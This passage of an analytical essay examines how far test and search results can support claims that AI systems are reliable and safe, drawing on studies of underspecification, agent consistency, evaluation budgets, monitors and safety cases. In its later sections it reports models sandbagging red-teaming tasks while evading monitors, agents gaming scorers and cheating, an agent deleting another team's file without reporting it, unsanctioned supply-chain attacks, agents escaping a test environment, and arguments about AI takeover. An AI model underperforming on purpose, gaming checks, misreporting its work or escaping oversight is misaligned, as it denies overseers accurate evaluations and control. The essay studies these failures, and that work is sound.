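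If the winner fails and the team retests other candidates until one passes, the team is searching again. If every candidate fails 1% of the time, 14 such retests give an even chance of at least one false pass.

Real candidates differ in reliability, so a clean record is some evidence that a candidate is reliable. Suppose half of the 50 candidates fail 1% of the time and the other half fail 0.1% of the time. About 19 of the better candidates and one of the worse ones should get through 300 trials without a failure, so a randomly chosen candidate with a clean record has about a 94% chance of being one of the better ones. The search has removed most of the worse candidates, but the test results can't be used to distinguish among the roughly 20 that remain.

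### Equal scores, different behaviour

Candidates with the same test results may behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data of the usual kind. Nothing in the procedure then favors the model that will do best on other kinds of data.

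To look for such differences, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. They tested each one on ordinary ImageNet photos, on strongly altered versions of those photos, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
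| Ordinary photos | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

Changing the random seed made about 20 times as much difference to accuracy on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones. A model's score on ordinary photos was also a poor guide to which altered photos it would handle well. The wider spread in accuracy means that the alterations hurt some models more than others, rather than making the photos equally harder for all of them.

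Average accuracy still fell by much more than the spread between seeds. Pixelation lowered it by 56 points, so choosing the best of these seeds would have recovered only a small part of the loss. The experiment also used the benchmark's most severe versions of these distortions. It is good evidence that there can be real differences between models with equal scores, but it doesn't show that the differences will be large in ordinary use.

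A medical case is closer to ordinary use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina, again changing only the seed for the last stage of training. The versions' results varied more on photos from a camera type absent from the training data. The confidence scores of two versions were similarly accurate on the four familiar camera types, but differed markedly in accuracy on the new one. The new-camera test had only 287 photos, against 3,712 in the standard test, but this difference did not easily explain the extra variation.

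Similar results exist for language models. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many small models to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted both the rule that a string has as many opening as closing brackets and the rule that the brackets nest properly. Models with perfect accuracy on held-out strings of the usual kind behaved differently from one another on strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as ")(". The task was artificial and built to be ambiguous, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found a related effect in practical language models. After further training on the same data with the same settings, models that differed only in their random seed received different scores for harmful answers.

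When several candidates score equally on a standard test set, engineers can't use that test to choose which one to release. They have to decide how they expect conditions in use to differ from the test set, such as a new camera, and test each candidate under those conditions. They can't rely on tests of another model from the same training procedure, even one with the same score.

### An agent that succeeds once

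Another difficulty is that an AI agent can succeed at a task and then fail when it tries again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces this to chance events during a run, unclear instructions and variation in how agents approach a task.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose one agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the others, while a second has a 90% chance of solving each task. Both average 90%, but over five attempts, the first succeeds every time on 90% of the tasks and the second on only about 59%. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but this wouldn't work for the second, which can fail on any task.

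In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. They repeated every task five times, reworded instructions and introduced faults in the agents' tools. Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but their combined measure of reliability rose only a little. Most agents handled tool faults well, but many remained sensitive to harmless changes in wording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

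The size of the gap depends partly on the measure. The combined score includes consistency, and an agent that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent on it. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore scores lower on consistency, although most users would prefer the improved agent. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent set-up per benchmark and did not compare models with equal scores.

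Nadgir and colleagues come closer to making that comparison. On their corrected version of CORE-Bench, which has 39 tasks, several leading agents had accuracies too close to separate statistically but differed in how consistently they worked. In a small sample of five agents, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, so accuracy gave some indication of consistency.

One agent solved all 39 tasks. Its true success rate could still be as low as 91%, based on the usual 95% confidence interval, which doesn't account for the agent being the best of 20. The model it used, Claude Opus 4.6, solved only 82% of the tasks when run with different software. A test result therefore applies to the whole agent, including its tools and instructions, not just to the model.

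Twelve agents did about as well on new subjects as on the original benchmark, solving between 84% and 100% of 19 tasks drawn mostly from engineering and physics. Underspecification makes failure under new conditions possible, but tests like these are needed to measure how often it happens.

### Matching the tests to use

A system's failure rate in use is the average of its failure rates in different situations, weighted by how common each situation is. Suppose the message sorter mishandles 0.1% of messages in English and 2% of those in other languages. If 1% of the test messages are in other languages, its failure rate in the test will be about 0.12%. If the share in use is 10%, the rate will be 0.29%, more than twice as high, although the model hasn't changed.

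To recalculate the average failure rate when the mix of languages changes, the team needs a separate rate for each language, not just the overall rate. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with older software, where an operating system's reliability differed greatly from one site to another and nobody knew how to use a failure rate measured at one site to predict the rate at the next.

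Tests built from real conversations can come closer to the mix of conversations a model has in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) simulated deployment this way to estimate how often a new language model would misbehave after release. The estimates were informative, and they were more accurate than estimates from conversations that researchers had picked because they were likely to cause trouble. Such conversations are useful for finding failures but exaggerate how common they are. Simulations based on public collections of chats also worked, so outside researchers can use the method without a company's private records.

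Even when test conditions match the conditions of use exactly, later changes can end the match. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Engineers use past examples to set the size of these sets so that they contain the right answer 90% of the time. On one dataset, the sets contained the right answer an average of 90.2% of the time across eight models when the model settings were the same for the past examples and in use, but only 63.9% when the settings differed. These settings included the model's numerical precision and the randomness of its answers, which an operator might change just to save memory or make the answers more varied. On another dataset, the drop was smaller, from 91.2% to 82.7%.

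Pan and colleagues conclude that engineers must record every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it may affect. For a system that learns from its own experience, each lasting update counts as a repair that needs checking. This requirement is hard to meet because an agent's tools and the documents it consults may change without its owner doing anything.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

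In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends reliance on well-tested systems that nobody can explain. He points out that doctors often rely on treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

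A plausible explanation can also mislead people who trust it over trial results. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a randomised trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, against 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

This is a strong reply to the claim that reliability always requires an explanation. It also sets a higher standard than most searches meet. Drug companies screen many compounds, but they don't release the winner on the strength of that result. They test it again on new patients, under a protocol that fixes the dose, the kind of patient and the measure of success in advance. London himself wants regulators to limit each AI system to the tasks on which tests have established its accuracy.

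Researchers also keep collecting evidence on drugs after approval, because trials can miss rare side effects. By the rule of three, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect can rule out only rates above about one in 1,000. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, five years after its approval in the United States, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

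A software team that wants to follow this example has to count uses as well as failures. Ten reported failures in 1,000 uses is a much higher rate than ten in a million. Pan and colleagues complain that reports of AI incidents often omit the number of uses. The team also has to look for failures that nobody reports, for instance by checking a random sample of the messages the model marked as not urgent.

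Software is easier to test than medicine in some ways, because engineers can copy a model exactly and run it millions of times without harming anyone. But a drug's formula stays the same after approval, while a company may update its model every month.

### Which process is reliable?

Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek give a more general defence, which they call computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). On their view, a person can be justified in believing a computer simulation's result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process step by step. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program and comparing its results with the world, from testing whether the results hold when the assumptions change, from the program's record of successes and failures, and from expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the idea to medical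 AI.

A reliabilist view lets engineers trust a design without knowing why it won a search, but it faces the generality problem, as other forms of reliabilism do. It is unclear whether the process that must be reliable is the trained model, the procedure that trained it, or the search that chose the procedure. D'Amour's eye-disease models came from one procedure and scored alike on the standard test, but they performed differently on images from a new camera. Evidence about the procedure was not enough to show how any one model would perform on those images.

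A good record for the search itself provides only modest support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and we had no opinion about it beforehand, the chance that the next one will succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes, the formula gives a new system an 11/12 chance of success, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. It assumes that the new system is the same kind of product as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are, so engineers can't easily check that assumption.

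Defining the class of cases takes as much care as defining the process. A model may be reliable on "retinal photos from the four familiar cameras" but unreliable on "retinal photos". Both descriptions fit every photo in the standard test, so a hospital can't tell from the results alone which one to rely on. It also needs someone who knows that the type of camera might matter.

That knowledge is much less than a full explanation of the model. It can come from experience with earlier models, from tests under changed conditions or from looking inside the network. In the experiment with brackets, simple patterns in a model's attention (the weights it gives to different parts of a string) helped researchers predict which rule it would follow on new strings, even when the model did not use those patterns directly to apply the rule. A computational reliabilist can accept all of this as evidence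 that the tested cases resemble the ones to come.

If the messages team retests its chosen model on 300 fresh emergencies and it catches them all, the team can say that this version, with its current prompt and settings, misses fewer than about 1% of emergencies like those in the sample. If the company starts accepting voice messages, the team will need to test the model on those before making the same claim about them.

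## What search results can show about safety

The messages team can test its model on new emergencies because emergencies are common enough to collect and the people reporting them aren't trying to fool the model. Some harms are much harder to sample. They may be too rare to appear in any test of practical size, happen only when someone deliberately provokes them, or not occur until systems become capable of causing them.

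A low failure rate is less reassuring when someone is trying to make the model fail, because they can keep trying and often reuse whatever works. By the rule of three, someone who makes 300 independent attempts to trick a model, each with a 1% chance of working, has a 95% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, includes contests in which people try to make models break their rules. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. At 0.3%, an attacker would need about 1,000 independent attempts for the same 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and some attackers are much better or more persistent than others. By Gray Swan's count, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants had ever succeeded.

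A developer might still argue from test results to safety like this:

1. The company chose a training recipe because models trained with it scored well on behavioural tests.
2. The tests cover the harms that matter.
3. The models behave in use as they do in tests.
4. More capable successors will respond to the recipe in the same way.
5. Therefore, the recipe will keep the company's models safe.

A search log can confirm that the company chose the recipe based on its scores. The other premises need separate evidence, and much of the evidence people offer for them comes from searches for failures that found none.

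### Finding and failing to find

One verified success shows that a model can do something dangerous. Failed attempts don't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because no search covers every prompt, tool and amount of effort that might reveal it.

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had deliberately left no way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. A single success would have proved that the model could break in, and 12 out of 12 also shows, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions. The conditions matter because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the network had no security staff, AISI had switched off the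 model's safeguards, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. The more likely the search was to find the ability if it existed, the more strongly this failure suggests that the model lacked it. Suppose evaluators start with even odds that a model has some dangerous ability. If their search would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that the model has it to 9%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, the probability is still 41%.

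Evaluators can estimate this figure by testing the search on known cases. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in records of agents' work, and checked it against examples that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds. The check may also overestimate how well the monitor finds other cheating, because it only uses examples that people managed to spot.

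### More effort, more ability

The amount of effort put into a search can change the result a lot. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, could reliably solve security tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could reliably solve tasks that take a skilled person about four hours.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave models larger budgets, let them summarise earlier work when they ran out of room, and allowed repeated submissions. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score by 11.7 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3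 points.

The size of the FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct. This is sensible for testing whether an ability exists, but it exaggerates how often a user would get the right answer. A flat curve like HealthBench's may mean only that this way of using the budget didn't help. On AISI's short security tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit, so their scores are lower bounds.

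A model may also fail because it isn't trying. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that the model underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Researchers can respond by training the model on the dangerous task to see whether the ability emerges. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), continued failure after this training supports "a stronger safety case", but a model that recognises the training's purpose may conceal what it can do.

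### Safety training found by search

Searches can also find ways to make models safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained a small open model with each one for about 30 minutes and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions. An automatic check disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

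The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of a method's improvements across benchmarks, where each improvement was the share of that benchmark's shortfall the method removed. A method that removed 60% of the shortfall on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. This rule pushes the search towards methods that help on every benchmark.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so for the final check they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour in another. The chosen methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the methods reduced the failures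 themselves and didn't merely fit the benchmarks. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the two groups worked under very different conditions. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, about four for each, and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' winning method was chosen from about 150, many of them built on earlier results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases its score upward, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

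Beyond the ten measures, the study supports the claim that AI agents can improve a model's behaviour where people have already built several good tests of it. It doesn't show that agents can reduce failures nobody knows how to score, and models did poorly in TASTE when they had to judge safety proposals without running them. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

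### When the search optimizes the safety test

A safety test becomes weaker evidence about a model once a search has used it to choose that model. Suppose a test for lying catches clumsy lies but misses skilful ones. Of 100 training recipes, ten make a model honest, five make it a skilful liar, and the other 85 leave it a clumsy liar. Honest models and skilful liars both get perfect scores, so a search that keeps a top scorer has a one-in-three chance of choosing a skilful liar, compared with one in 20 if the recipe were picked at random.

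The search was still worth running, because it raised the chance of getting an honest model from 10% to 67%. But repeating the same test can't distinguish honest models from models that deceive skilfully enough to pass it, so researchers need a different test that the search has not used.

Chen and colleagues did not use Petri to choose methods in their main experiments, but in a later experiment they used it as the score to maximise. In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best one reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because this method was selected for its Petri score, the 65% is probably too high, and it is weaker evidence of safety than the Petri results for the small models.

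Agents can also exploit a score deliberately. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

### Harms that the tests leave out

Testers often learn what to test for by accident. During a routine security test in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later built simulations to measure this behaviour in new models.

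*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommends that developers start with the worst outcomes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, then work out what skills, tools and resources an attacker would need, and state their assumptions. This gives them a reason for choosing particular tests. But they identify the worst outcomes partly by studying past attacks, so they may overlook a harm that has no precedent.

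Reports from users can reveal failures that a developer's tests omit. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. An automatic classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). A developer who tested only for reward hacking would miss many of the problems that users complain about. The collection doesn't record how many times the agents were used in total, so it can't show how common these problems are.

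### What a cheating rate means

In December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker listed how often 20 models cheated when working as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

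A gap that large is strong evidence that the two models behave differently in these scenarios. Smaller gaps are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leading models could easily be due to chance.

A cheating rate, like an agent's average success rate, doesn't show how failures are distributed. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, or if it cheated in 0.8% of its runs on every scenario.

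To turn the rate into a forecast, a company also needs to know how often similar opportunities to cheat come up in its own work. If they come up in one task in 100, a model with a rate of 4.1% would cheat on about one task in 2,400, and a model with a rate of 62.8% would cheat on about one in 160. A company can't learn how often they come up from the published rates, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and did not sample them from any company's work.

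An agent's behavior can depend as much on its setting as on its model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

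People also draw conclusions from such rates about more serious harms. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Faisal mentions some evidence for this, an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a model that seldom cheats is not necessarily safe in other ways. The tracker's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's material ranked models quite differently, with Google's newest models among the strongest.

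### More capable successors

Chen and colleagues' methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large, which supports the premise that successor models will respond to a recipe the same way. But a new generation usually differs in more than size, and Nguyen points out that most regularities in deep learning support predictions only within closely related settings.

Newer models can also behave worse than older ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when asked only to complete a security test, attacked simulated targets outside the test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. It attacked software that others depend on in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such actions. OpenAI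 may have changed its training between models, so AISI's comparison isn't a clean test of whether a recipe carries over. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. Together, these results show that behaviour doesn't automatically improve or worsen as models become more capable.

Some failures can't appear until a model has the necessary ability. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, so nobody could observe what it would do after breaking into a network like that. Extrapolating ability from earlier models doesn't fully solve this problem. AISI had estimated that the length of security tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but two newer models then far exceeded that trend.

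### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its servers. It could argue that the agent can't cause serious damage, that it won't try, or that safeguards would stop it. Search results can support each of these claims but can't establish any of them on their own.

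| Claim | Evidence from searches | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't cause the damage | Failed attempts with safeguards off and large budgets | A description of possible attacks, scores that have stopped rising with effort, and reasons to think the model was trying |
| The agent won't try | Low rates of misbehaviour on tests that played no part in its training | Records from actual use, including the number of tasks, and tests in teams as well as alone |
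| Safeguards would stop it | Failed attacks on the safeguards | How often monitors miss known misbehaviour, and whether staff can respond in time |

If the agent ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, the Zero Energy result would make it very hard to argue that the agent can't attack a network. The company would have to rely on the other two claims, and AISI's test can't support either of them because it measured what the model could do when instructed to attack and with its safeguards disabled.

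The company can carefully combine the evidence for the two claims. Suppose the agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 80% of these attempts. If the company runs a million tasks a month, the agent would make about 100 attempts a month and the monitor would miss about 20. But if the developer trained the agent against a similar monitor, the remaining attempts may be the ones that monitors miss, and the number of undetected attempts could be closer to 100.

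Published safety documents already contain many of these ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on dangerous abilities, safeguards, possible threats and internal use of the models. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises a pilot assessment of four AI companies, in which the evaluation group METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to operate outside their developers' control. METR considered 44 incidents of misbehaviour, test results and the performance of monitors, which caught over 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. It concluded that agents could plausibly begin to operate outside their developers' control on a small scale. To turn such material into a safety case, a company must also state which claim each result supports and what finding would make it withdraw that claim.

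### When an error can't be undone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that trial and error can't make an AI safe if it is far more capable than humans. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the chapter *An Alchemy, Not a Science* describes AI companies' approach to this problem as alchemy, the word used in the 2017 debate.

They argue that people can correct today's AI because it isn't powerful enough to stop them, but that a sufficiently capable AI that wanted to kill everyone would succeed, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to do this, but the methods have to work on the first AI that could. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains the comparisons they draw with other fields. Defects in a space probe often appear only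 after launch, when engineers can't reach it. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to withstand an opponent who looks for whatever the designers overlooked. In their view, using each generation of AI to help make the next one safer doesn't solve the problem, because the systems that people can safely test operate under "a different regime".

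Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that there is no reason to expect a sharp line between harmless and unstoppable systems. (The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI.) They expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can find and fix problems. They point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

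Barnett and colleagues also think evidence from existing systems should count for more than a theory about future ones. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour reveals little about a model's aims, because companies trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues object that, by the same reasoning, a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone. If a theory fits whatever today's models do and makes predictions only about future ones, nobody can test it in time.

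This is a serious objection to being as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares are. But friendly behaviour isn't evidence for one theory over another if both predict it. An AI with harmful aims might behave well while it was too weak to succeed, so good behaviour would be only weak evidence about its aims. The co-worker comparison also relies on people's long experience of what co-workers with cookies usually intend, and people have no such experience with systems more capable than themselves.

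The two sides also disagree about what counts as a trial. If every conversation is a trial, there have been billions, and almost none led to serious harm. If each generation of models is a trial, there have been perhaps eight, and Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a series of similar products would give the ninth a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If the only trial that matters is the first system capable of overpowering humanity, no trial has happened yet.

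Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't clearly explain why they expect such a sharp divide between the systems people can study safely and the first ones that could kill everyone. If progress is gradual, improving safety step by step could keep working. He adds that this uncertainty shouldn't reassure sceptics, since even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

An incident Faisal describes fits parts of both accounts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. People discovered the attack and could respond, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But the environment was supposed to make the test safe, and it failed to contain the agents. A developer who relies on trial and error needs some reason to think people will notice the next serious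 failure in time to reverse it, and past recoveries are only limited evidence that they will.
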